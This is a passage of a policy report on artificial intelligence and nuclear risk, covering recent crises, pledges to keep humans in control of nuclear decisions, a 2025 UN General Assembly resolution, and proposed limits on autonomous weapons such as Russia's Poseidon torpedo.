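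Some of this has happened without AI playing a known part. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, cites the cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and cyber operations during the war that set off false missile alarms. AI could make such operations easier or more effective, but the confusion comes mainly from using the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war.

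### The BrahMos strike on Rawalpindi

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later claimed that the government had only 30–45 seconds to assess whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues conclude that Pakistan now has a significant incentive to use more AI so that it can respond faster.

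The figure deserves some caution, as it is a politician's claim that Su and colleagues took from an Indian newspaper. BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometre a second, so it would travel 30–45 kilometres in 30–45 seconds, and Rawalpindi is farther than that from Indian-held territory. The adviser was probably describing the time left once Pakistan had detected the missile, which is plausible if it was flying low.

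On either reading, the missile's speed and the distance between the two countries caused the shortage of time, not AI. Su and colleagues, citing an article from a Pakistani research institute, say that these missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition, but such software would affect what the missile hit and would barely change how long Pakistan had to react. For comparison, US assessments quoted in The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one* indicate that China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive from the United States, so Beijing would still have most of that time to react.

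More AI would not necessarily have helped Pakistan either. Software could have tracked the missile sooner or predicted its target more accurately, but it could not have determined what the warhead contained, which was the question the adviser said his government had to answer.

Wan points to a different use of AI in the same crisis, artificially generated content that spread false stories of strikes on strategic targets and of captured territory. Mainstream broadcasters in both countries repeated these stories, and India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news. Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have led to a longer conflict, possibly including a direct nuclear confrontation. How easily is hard to prove, but AI visibly affected what people believed during a crisis between nuclear-armed states, an effect the BrahMos case does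 not show.

### Ukraine's strikes on bombers and radars

In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. SIPRI's researchers describe the drones as AI-guided or AI-enabled. The radars may be the most worrying targets, because Russia relies on them to detect a nuclear attack by the United States. Damage to them makes it harder for Russia to detect a real attack or recognize a false alarm.

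SIPRI's papers disagree on the damage from the biggest operation, the June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, code-named Spider Web. Wan says that 117 drones were used and that 10–13 of the disabled bombers could carry nuclear weapons, relying on the Russian news site Pravda.ru. The Yearbook puts the damage at around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, which would match Wan's figure only if Russia had between 30 and 39 of them.

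The evidence on AI's role is also thin. Wan says that Ukraine trained the drones "through artificial intelligence". Su and colleagues rely on a Kyiv Post report that Ukraine had trained the AI at an aviation museum, presumably to recognize old Soviet bombers. Neither paper establishes how much of the flying human pilots did, or whether the attack would have failed without AI. AI probably made the operation more effective, but Russia would have had the same reason for alarm if a person had steered every drone.

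Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 includes drones among the "aerospace attacks" that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. After the Spider Web strikes, some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The strikes show that a state without nuclear weapons can damage another state's nuclear forces with cheap equipment, and that such damage does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation.

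### Whether the risks are new

Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether military AI creates new risks or worsens old ones, but they do not fully answer the question. In their conclusion, they describe the influence of AI as "complex and potentially destabilizing" and call for more work on particular scenarios. Most of the risks they describe, however, are old ones getting worse. They write that AI may amplify the dangers of entanglement and exacerbate automation bias, which they say is not new.

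That is probably the right answer for now, and it fits the cases. Petrov's alarm came from automation that predated machine learning, the BrahMos missile was dangerous because it was fast and launched from nearby, and Russia's bombers were exposed on known airfields. SIPRI reported that Lora Saalman made a similar judgement when its 2020 report was published, calling AI technologies "enablers" that were unlikely to trigger nuclear use by themselves.

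The risk most likely to be new is that many people could come to rely on the same flawed AI model. Human advisers disagree, and a leader can sometimes learn from the disagreement. If every headquarters used copies of one model, they might all misread an enemy in the same way, and their matching reports would look like confirmation. Chernavskikh and Palayer raise a similar concern when they warn about AI-generated insights "saturating" strategic assessments. Government groupthink is a precedent even for this risk, but software could spread the same error much faster.

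The question matters because old risks may need only better versions of existing remedies. SIPRI considered it at a workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 September 2025, where diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios. SIPRI's announcement of the workshop contains no findings. SIPRI promised that the discussions would inform a later publication, which does not appear to have come out yet.

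### What could slow adoption

All these dangers depend on governments adopting the technology. Nuclear command systems have used AI in a broad sense since the cold war, in the form of programs that follow rules written by their developers. These programs help identify missile launches, for example, and pass the information to people for validation. They are predictable and easy to inspect, but developers have to keep updating the rules for new situations. In a 2024 paper, Chernavskikh finds good reasons for states to hesitate before they go beyond such programs to machine learning, including large general-purpose models.

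Unreliability was the most obvious risk. General-purpose models sometimes produce invented facts in a confident tone, and the chief technology officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency suggested treating them as a "crazy, drunk friend". Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's principles. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry had similar doubts about using AI in the country's Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese experts saw untrustworthy systems as an obstacle for their own armed forces.

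Fitting new models into old military systems would likely require extensive modifications. Governments also often keep their nuclear red lines deliberately vague, so a model trained to find patterns may struggle when an adversary is trying not to reveal any.

Money, talent and computer chips were further obstacles. By the end of 2023 developers in the United States had created 109 general-purpose models, compared with 20 in China and 8 in the United Kingdom. The United States and its allies accounted for 92 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Western sanctions led Russia to scale back its national plans for AI and concentrate first on making its own microelectronics. Chernavskikh concluded that advanced AI might not be worth the cost for some nuclear-armed states.

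Some parts of this assessment are more dated than others. Payne's crisis games show that models have become much more capable, but also that better reasoning does not guarantee cautious advice. Cost is less of a barrier because several developers now publish powerful models that anyone can download, so a state no longer needs to train its own. It would still need suitable hardware, and it would have to trust a model whose training data it could not fully inspect. That might be acceptable for summarizing reports but much less so for missile warning. Crisis data is still almost as scarce, since the fighting of May 2025 added only one case.

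Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and also identified areas where AI could be useful. Some specialists cited by Chernavskikh expect states to keep relying on rule-based programs for nuclear tasks because the consequences of failure are so great. AI faces fewer obstacles in conventional forces, which already use it and can tolerate more mistakes. A government could therefore keep machine learning out of its nuclear command system and still face most of the dangers that Chernavskikh and Palayer describe.

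## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the final decision, while others also cover the work that leads up to it and the orders that follow. None is legally binding, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether governments keep them.

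### How the wording changed between 2022 and 2024

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the fullest pledge in a working paper for the NPT review conference, dated 29 July 2022. According to SIPRI's March 2025 paper, they promised human "control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a government's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised not to rush such a decision in a crisis, so that leaders would have enough time to learn the facts and weigh their options. This second promise doesn't mention AI, but more time to think gives leaders more control, whatever software they use.

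The United States made a similar pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Including "terminate" is useful because an order to stop also has to get through.

In February 2023 the US State Department published a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which included the 2022 language on human control. The version launched internationally that November omitted this language, and by November 2024, 58 states had endorsed that version. SIPRI's two papers explain the omission differently. According to the March paper, US consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Su and colleagues write in the October report that officials of non-nuclear-armed states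 had questioned the principle itself. Both accounts can be true, since most US allies have no nuclear weapons. More discussion might satisfy allies who were unsure, but those who object to the principle would want different wording.

The same language appeared again in the Blueprint for Action at the second REAIM summit, on 9–10 September 2024. (The main text of SIPRI's March paper says November, but its footnote has the correct dates.) More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint.

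On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was a diplomatic achievement because it committed two rivals to the same wording, but it was much narrower than the 2022 pledge, which also covered the actions that inform and execute a decision. The United States had also sought a joint commitment from all five NPT nuclear weapon states, but Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss one.

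### Where the nine nuclear-armed states stand

In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from India, Israel, North Korea or Russia. India has since taken one. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told a United Nations disarmament meeting that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

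The last column of the table shows how each state voted on a General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command systems.

| State | What it has said about human control | Vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Joint statement with the United States, 2024: decision to use nuclear weapons only | Abstained |
| France | 2022 working paper; REAIM Blueprint | Against |
| Russia | No clear official position; remarks by its missile-force commander | Against |
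| United Kingdom | 2022 working paper; REAIM Blueprint | Against |
| United States | 2022 working paper and Nuclear Posture Review; REAIM Blueprint; joint statement with China | Against |
| India | Statement at the United Nations, 2026: decision to use nuclear weapons only | Abstained |
| Israel | No clear official position | Against |
| North Korea | No clear official position | Against |
| Pakistan | REAIM Blueprint | Abstained |

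Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some official commitment to human control, but only France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States have accepted wording that covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russia's position is the hardest to determine. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a December 2024 interview that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks had not been fully studied. He added that nuclear weapons needed "constant human attention", but the word "currently" leaves him room to change his position. Su and colleagues write that all five NPT nuclear weapon states have broadly accepted human control as an implicit norm. For Russia, however, their evidence consists mainly of this interview and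 Western studies of what Russian experts think.

### The General Assembly resolution of December 2025

States without nuclear weapons then tried to set the rule themselves. Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the draft, which the United Nations published as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

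The UN General Assembly adopted the final text of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. In it, member states demand that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. They urge the nuclear weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They also call for states to work out common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums.

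The demand covers whole systems, and in that respect it is broader than any pledge a nuclear-armed state has made. But "oversight" may be a weaker requirement than "involvement", because a supervisor can oversee work without taking part in it.

The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, as listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

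The states' explanations suggest that they objected to the resolution's scope and timing rather than to human control. France and the United Kingdom voted against the text even though it takes note of their own pledge to keep humans in control. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that these two and the United States objected because the text omitted the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems. China abstained for similar reasons. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear weapon states had done so among themselves. Pakistan objected partly because the resolution left out AI risks outside nuclear command.

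Pakistan had a point, since the resolution would not stop a government from using AI to hunt for a rival's missile launchers.

US policy has changed most clearly on international rules. In 2024 the United States voted for a more general resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". France and the United Kingdom did not oppose the 2025 resolution. The Trump administration may therefore be willing to keep humans in control of US nuclear weapons while refusing to negotiate about what this means.

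Mennesson and Harjani regard the nuclear resolution as a first step towards a continuing discussion, because it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* instead describes it as a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The NPT is of little help for now, since its 2026 Review Conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

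### What SIPRI wants to add

Su and colleagues propose that all nine nuclear-armed states adopt a declaration on human control, and that other states join them. They include allies because a nuclear-armed state might consult them before using its weapons. An ally's government could not order a strike, but it could influence the decision by passing on an AI-generated assessment. Some NATO members would also help carry out a strike under the alliance's nuclear-sharing arrangements.

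India's statement suggests that governments can accept the principle one at a time, outside any negotiation. The remaining three will be harder to persuade. Israel can hardly promise to keep humans in control of weapons it does not officially acknowledge, and Russia has already resisted a joint pledge.

Su and colleagues also suggest restoring the sentence that was dropped from the US declaration in 2023. This would add little for countries that have since endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, which contains the same language, but it could be worthwhile for those that accepted only the declaration. However, the United States would have to reopen a text from the previous administration while it is voting against much milder documents on military AI.

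The most valuable proposal from SIPRI's researchers is to work out what the pledges require. No government has fully explained which actions it considers "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. In the March paper, the researchers recommend a two-tier approach. All nine nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle of human control. They would then identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most, such as particular parts of nuclear command or delivery vehicles, and agree on technical red lines for them.

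### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A human in the loop must approve an action before a system takes it, while a human on the loop can only step in. The difference matters most when the officer responsible is confused, absent or cut off, because a system that needs approval then does nothing, while a supervised system carries on. In a nuclear launch system, waiting for approval could cause a delay, but carrying on without it could start a war.

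"Meaningful human control" is meant to describe the quality of a person's involvement. It usually implies that the person understands the situation well enough, and has enough time and authority, to make a real choice. Someone who must press a button within five seconds of a computer's recommendation is in the loop but has little meaningful control. States have not agreed on a definition. Russia rejects the word "meaningful" in talks on autonomous weapons and also regards discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" as inappropriate.

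### From the sensor to the launch order

The 2022 phrase can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading requires a person to approve each important step but allows software to do any amount of the work beforehand. The broad reading also requires that people be able to form their own judgement of anything that could change the decision. A hypothetical missile alert illustrates the difference.

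The alert begins when a satellite detects heat that may come from a rocket. Software then selects what an officer sees. The hypothetical warning system in the previous section assessed 10,000 ambiguous events a year, or about 27 a day, which a team of officers could easily review. But the software would have picked those events out of far more data, and the officers would never see what it discarded. A state could satisfy the narrow reading by having a person check every alarm, but the broad reading would also require some check on the discarded data, such as having people regularly inspect a sample.

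At the assessment stage, if the software labels the event a probable attack and an officer confirms it, the narrow reading is satisfied. On the broad reading, the confirmation counts only if the officer can reach a conclusion without relying on the label, for example by checking a radar whose data the same model has not processed. Otherwise, automation bias could reduce the officer's role to a formality.

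The officer's report then goes to staff who prepare options for the leader. If software offers three ways of striking back but omits waiting, the leader still chooses, but from an incomplete list. Much of this work takes place years earlier. In the United States, according to Su and colleagues, military commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the defence secretary approves the nuclear plans. AI could influence a nuclear decision by helping to choose a target in peacetime, when nobody is in a hurry or regards the software as part of a crisis. The narrow reading would probably allow this as long as officials approved the plan, while the broad reading would require them to examine how the software chose the target.

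The pledges agree most on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could still give a conditional order in advance, such as to launch if several sensors indicate nuclear explosions. A person would then have made the decision, but a machine would determine whether the conditions had been met. The wording that Biden and Xi used does not clearly rule this out. The General Assembly's wording might, depending on whether a machine applying an earlier order counts as having "initiated" a decision.

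Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine shows why the conditions for nuclear use matter. One condition is the receipt of data on a ballistic missile launch, which software might be able to establish. Others depend on how badly an attack has harmed important state or military infrastructure, or on whether a conventional attack poses a critical threat, which takes political judgement to decide. Su and colleagues think studying such conditions could give governments something more concrete to discuss, even with states that have said little about AI.

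Last, the order has to reach the forces. Communications software could route it around a damaged relay without anyone approving the change. This step is surely critical to executing the decision, but putting a person at every relay would slow the message and might add errors, so the broad reading needs a limit here. People should authorize and authenticate the order, and software should be allowed to deliver it unaltered. The same rule should apply to an order to stop.

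The interpretations differ most over assessments and options, where SIPRI's researchers see some of the greatest risks from AI. Governments have found it easiest to agree about the decision itself, which no leader is eager to hand over to AI anyway. The 2022 phrase also lets each government decide what counts as "critical".

### What carries over from the debate on autonomous weapons

SIPRI takes several of its ideas from talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons within the United Nations since 2014. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humans should keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. SIPRI's two-tier approach also resembles proposals in these talks to prohibit some autonomous weapons and set limits on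 the rest.

According to a 2024 United Nations report on the talks, human operators should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They should also be able to exercise judgement, restrict the weapon's targets and area of operation, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off.

Some of the list is useful for nuclear command. Officials could ask whether an officer knows what a warning system can and cannot detect, and whether the staff could carry on if they switched it off. But much of the list is based on the assumption that the danger lies in the weapon. A nuclear missile flying to a target that people selected years ago might meet the Red Cross test even if the president decided to launch it because of faulty software. Crews cannot recall a ballistic missile, so the power to interrupt an attack matters only before launch.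 Limits on the area and duration of an attack also give little protection when one weapon can destroy a city.

The legal standard is also difficult to transfer from autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons. In the autonomous weapons debate, one purpose of human control is to ensure that attacks comply with the laws of war. The Red Cross has called it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with those laws. If that is right, better human control cannot make nuclear use lawful, though it might prevent a launch by mistake.

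Applying the conventional standard to nuclear weapons could weaken some existing commitments. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, while its policy on autonomous weapons has a looser requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials consider "human in the loop" misleading for conventional weapons because it suggests constant control until impact.

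Su and colleagues therefore suggest discussing human control in nuclear systems separately from autonomous weapons. The outcome of recent UN talks on autonomous weapons supports their suggestion. A week of talks in November 2026 ended with a promise of further discussion within two years and no commitment to binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). About 100 countries had backed regulation, but Israel, Russia and the United States were among its opponents. A nuclear agreement would need the consent of the same three governments, and it should not have to wait for them to settle their dispute over autonomous weapons.

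### Does the pledge make nuclear use seem legitimate?

Officials of some non-nuclear-armed states have said in closed meetings that they worry the principle may lend legitimacy to human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Treating machine control as irresponsible can make human control sound responsible by comparison. Yet a president could order an unprovoked nuclear attack without breaking any of these pledges.

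The concern is reasonable, but careful drafting can address much of it. The sponsors of the UN General Assembly resolution inserted the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each paragraph that calls for human control. They also stated that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. Most non-nuclear-armed states that voted evidently could support a rule on those terms. But nuclear-armed states may not want to repeat this language in their own pledges. If the United States restored only the 2022 sentence to its declaration, the original objection would apply again.

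### Whether a promise without standards is worth having

In a 2024 article that Su and colleagues at SIPRI quote, Saltini and Pan argue that such commitments provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks and governance frameworks. The SIPRI researchers come close to agreeing, writing in their conclusion that human control may not be a meaningful safeguard without working definitions, technical benchmarks and ways to hold people accountable.

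The illusion could do harm, because a defence ministry that installed an unreliable model in its warning system could truthfully tell parliament that a human still makes the final decision. The pledge would then make it easier to avoid questions about the software. Verification cannot solve this problem for now, because adding AI may not change anything that an inspector or satellite can see, and governments are very unlikely to open their nuclear command systems to foreigners.

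The pledge has some value even in its present form. An official who opposes a dangerous project can point to a promise the government has already made. A government that wanted to automate nuclear launch would have to break its word or explain why its policy had changed. These benefits are modest, and they depend on officials and legislators being free to object, so they are least dependable in the most secretive states. They would grow if governments said which actions the promise covered, because violations would then be easier to identify.

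### The case for more automation

Human control may also weaken deterrence. A government that expects an attack to kill its leaders or cut their communications may fear that nobody could order retaliation. Automation could make retaliation more certain and so discourage the attack. SIPRI's March paper notes that states which feel at a strategic disadvantage may be more willing to accept the risks of AI. The argument for automation is strongest for these states, because they are the least confident that their forces would survive.

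An automatic system would also retaliate against attacks that had not happened. The invented warning system in the previous section raised one false alarm every ten years on average. If it could launch missiles by itself, the chance of an accidental launch within 30 years would be about 95 per cent.

A second system would give much less protection if the same things could fool both. Supporters of automation could argue that any sensible designer would include one, and if it had the same error rate and its mistakes were completely independent, both would raise a false alarm about the same event only once in a million years. But suppose one in every hundred false alarms came from something that fooled both, such as an unusual rocket launch or an error in data they shared. A joint false alarm would then occur about once in a thousand years, and the chance of an accidental launch within 30 years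 would be about 3 per cent, which is far too high for a nuclear war.

Submarines, spare communication links and a clear line of succession if the leader dies are better ways to protect the ability to retaliate. They all let a government wait without giving a machine the power to launch. Some automation, such as faster processing of radar data, can serve the same purpose. A sensible pledge would allow that kind of automation, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States said roughly that the General Assembly's text failed to do so.

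## Limits on particular weapons and military activities

A promise to keep humans in control doesn't specify which weapons a government must give up or what its forces must stop doing. SIPRI's researchers have proposed limits on both. Rules about weapons are easier to state but often harder to check than rules about conduct.

### Red lines for named systems

In their two-tier approach of March 2025, SIPRI researchers separated the general pledge from the technical red lines for practical reasons. Rules that define AI by its technical features could quickly go out of date as models become more efficient, and a rule that suits command networks may be useless for radars or delivery vehicles. The general pledge can stay in place while governments keep revising the specific rules beneath it.

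Nuclear-armed states would share their concerns, either in a sustained dialogue or by volunteering information, to decide where to draw the red lines. Coordinated national rules would cover conventional systems that affect nuclear forces, such as missile defences and underwater or space surveillance.

The March paper does not propose wording for a red line. A red line for a missile-warning radar might allow software to label an object but not to raise the alert level of any nuclear unit. An engineer could build a system to meet that rule, but could hardly do so for a requirement of "human control".

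Exchanging worries is awkward because each government has a reason to hide its worst fear and complain about something minor. If Pakistan told India that it feared AI analysis of satellite images above all, for example, India would learn that this was the technology to invest in. Governments could start with the fears that are already public. Chinese academics have written about the tracking of mobile launchers, and a US weapons laboratory has published a report on threats to submarines.

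### The proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

The ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems that Su and colleagues suggested in October 2025 would be a first red line. They argued for acting before any such system enters service, and there is some precedent for this. States banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967 and from the seabed in 1971, when no state was known to have put any there. States can give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces have bases and careers that depend on it.

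Yet one page earlier, Su and colleagues assume that blanket prohibitions are unlikely because states want strategic advantage. They don't explain why this prohibition would be an exception. The best explanation may be that most of the nine nuclear-armed states have no known plans for such a weapon, but Russia does have known plans for one.

Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every dual-capable platform, meaning one that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could build a nuclear-capable drone, call it conventional and keep it. But lifting capacity would be too broad a test of whether a platform is dual-capable. A US B61 nuclear bomb weighs roughly 320 kilograms, and the MQ-9 Reaper, a conventional drone, can carry about 1,700 kilograms. A ban based on lifting capacity would cover a large share of the world's bigger military drones, and no major air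 force would accept it. A better test would be whether the aircraft has the wiring and release equipment that a nuclear weapon needs.

### Poseidon in 2026

The obvious target of a ban is Russia's Poseidon, a 24-metre nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel 10,000 kilometres without a crew and dive to 1,000 metres. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018. In October 2025 he claimed that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time.

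The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class built to carry the Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, takes the date from Russian military blogs, as neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The submarine can reportedly carry six Poseidons and was due to enter service in 2020. It still has to finish its tests and be accepted by the navy, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*.

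Putin said on 26 July 2026 that Poseidon was in its final stage and would soon go on combat duty. However, according to Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon*, reports already described it as close to ready in February 2019, and the date has slipped several times since. On public evidence, Su and colleagues' belief that no autonomous nuclear system is in service still holds. That may soon change, because an older submarine, the *Belgorod*, has already carried Poseidon on tests, and Russia might not have to wait for the *Khabarovsk* before putting Poseidon into service.

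How long a Poseidon would travel alone matters more than its size. At 60–70 knots, the speed reported by the state news agency TASS, it would take 77 to 90 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so commanders probably couldn't recall it while it was deep underwater. They can't recall a ballistic missile either, but that arrives in about half an hour. Two governments could agree a ceasefire on the second day of a Poseidon's journey and have no way to stop it.

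William Alberque, a former arms control official for NATO and the United States, thinks Poseidon could in theory stay at sea for long periods, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. Honrada's *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами* relays speculation from an article in the US naval magazine *Proceedings* that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter, the system Moscow built to order retaliation if it lost contact with the country's leaders. Honrada also cites a 2021 Chatham House report that Russian officials describe Poseidon as a "multipurpose" weapon that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, which is the loophole that worries Su and colleagues.

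### What would count as autonomous

Su and colleagues do not define an autonomous nuclear weapon system, and the choice of definition largely determines which weapons a limit would cover. The table shows how three possible definitions apply to Poseidon, to an uncrewed aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and to a nuclear cruise missile that people launch but nobody supervises in flight.

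| Weapon | "Autonomous" = launches without a human order | "Autonomous" = chooses its own target | "Autonomous" = travels unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Not covered, unless Russia links it to an automatic system | Unknown; not covered if people set the target | Covered |
| Uncrewed dual-capable aircraft | Not covered if people order each attack | Depends on its software | Depends on whether a ground crew keeps control |
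| Nuclear cruise missile | Not covered | Not covered if people set the target | Covered |

A ban using the first meaning would be the easiest to agree on, but it might not affect any weapon that anyone is known to be building. The third meaning would cover Poseidon, but also cruise missiles that the United States has had in service since the early 1980s. France, Pakistan and Russia have nuclear cruise missiles too, and ballistic missiles also fly unsupervised, so a ban this broad would in effect be a disarmament treaty. Su and colleagues mention concerns about precision-guided weapons that nobody supervises up to the moment of impact, but do not make clear whether their ban should include them.

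An uncrewed aircraft that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons is the hardest case because it could be a conventional drone on one flight and a nuclear weapon system on the next, depending on the bomb loaded. Such an aircraft is plausible. The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber, which will carry both kinds of weapon, with the option of flying without a crew, though it plans to fly the aircraft with one.

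A more workable rule might be to keep nuclear weapons off any uncrewed vehicle that can patrol or wait after release. This would still allow ordinary missiles, which go straight to their targets. It would probably ban Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, if that can circle for long periods before attacking. Putin said in May 2026 that it too was in its final phase of development. Russia could still argue that Poseidon is only a slow missile with a fixed destination, and outsiders would need to see its programming to prove otherwise.

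### What the US Congress has done

Members of the US Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House of Representatives on 26 April 2023 and in the Senate on 1 May. It would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, without meaningful human control. The sponsors defined such control as human control over the targets and the time, place and manner of use.

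They had therefore chosen a meaning close to the first two in the table. The bill, which did not become law, would have allowed a cruise missile that people aimed and launched, and an American Poseidon with a preset target.

Congress adopted a weaker measure than the 2023 bill in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which President Joe Biden signed in December 2024. The measure is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. It is broader than the bill in one way, because it covers communications as well as launch and targeting. But it does not cut off money for a project that ignores it, whereas the bill would have given budget officials and auditors a rule to enforce.

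Neither text would stop software from misleading the president, who could then give a perfectly lawful order.

### Limiting conduct instead

Su and colleagues assume that bans on capabilities will mostly fail, so they propose rules about behaviour. They draw on two US-Soviet agreements and suggest building on a more recent naval code.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of dangerous provocations between the US and Soviet navies. Ships shadowing the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not hamper their movements. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger shipping, and officers from both navies meet every year to review incidents.

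The 1989 agreement on Dangerous Military Activities extended the idea to forces operating close to each other in peacetime, on land and in the air as well as at sea. It covers straying into the other side's territory, using lasers in harmful ways, disrupting operations in areas that both sides have marked for special caution, and interfering with command-and-control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. Its drafters were thinking of radio jamming when they wrote the rule on command-and-control networks, but it would be a good starting point for a rule on cyberattacks.

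The voluntary 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea provides standard signals and radio phrases for naval ships and aircraft to use in such encounters. Under the code, commanders should keep a safe distance and avoid pointing weapons or fire-control radars at others. China, France, Russia and the United States have joined, so it has a wider reach than the two cold war agreements.

An equivalent for submarine tracking with AI might contain these rules:

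- Uncrewed vessels may not ram, block or simulate attacks on submarines, and must keep their distance from any submarine they find.
- States may not interfere with communications between missile submarines and their commanders.
- States give several days' notice of exercises in which large numbers of uncrewed vessels will hunt for submarines.
- Each state answers for what its uncrewed vessels do, even when software chose the action, and explains incidents at an annual meeting.

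The first rule would apply to the "Underwater Great Wall", a system that China is allegedly pursuing. Su and colleagues describe drones that would wait at chokepoints, work with crewed ships to draw fire and expose an opponent's position, and ram targets. The rule concerns the collision, so it would apply whether a person or a program decided to ram.

Such rules suit submarines poorly for other reasons. The 1972 agreement worked because sailors could see and photograph what the other ship did. A submarine crew that detects a drone behind them cannot complain without revealing where they were, and often they will not know that anyone has found them. The cold war rules did little to protect submerged submarines. US and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and again in 1993.

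Su and colleagues' two examples of provocative activities fit the model even less well, and their footnotes do not support the details. They describe an Australian, British and US "test use" of AI to process sonar data in December 2023, but they cite an article whose headline is that the three countries "will test" the system. Their other example is a Chinese satellite, the Taijing-4 03, photographing a US Navy base at Norfolk, Virginia, in May 2024, for which they cite an *Asia Times* article from April 2022. The satellite may well have taken the picture, but an article published two years earlier can't be evidence for it.

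Neither example would involve an encounter even if it were better sourced. Analysing sonar recordings does not bring ships closer together, so a rule on safe distances would not cover it. Arms control also depends on satellite photography. In the 1972 agreements limiting their missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites when these were checking compliance. A rule against photographing naval bases would make the next treaty harder to verify.

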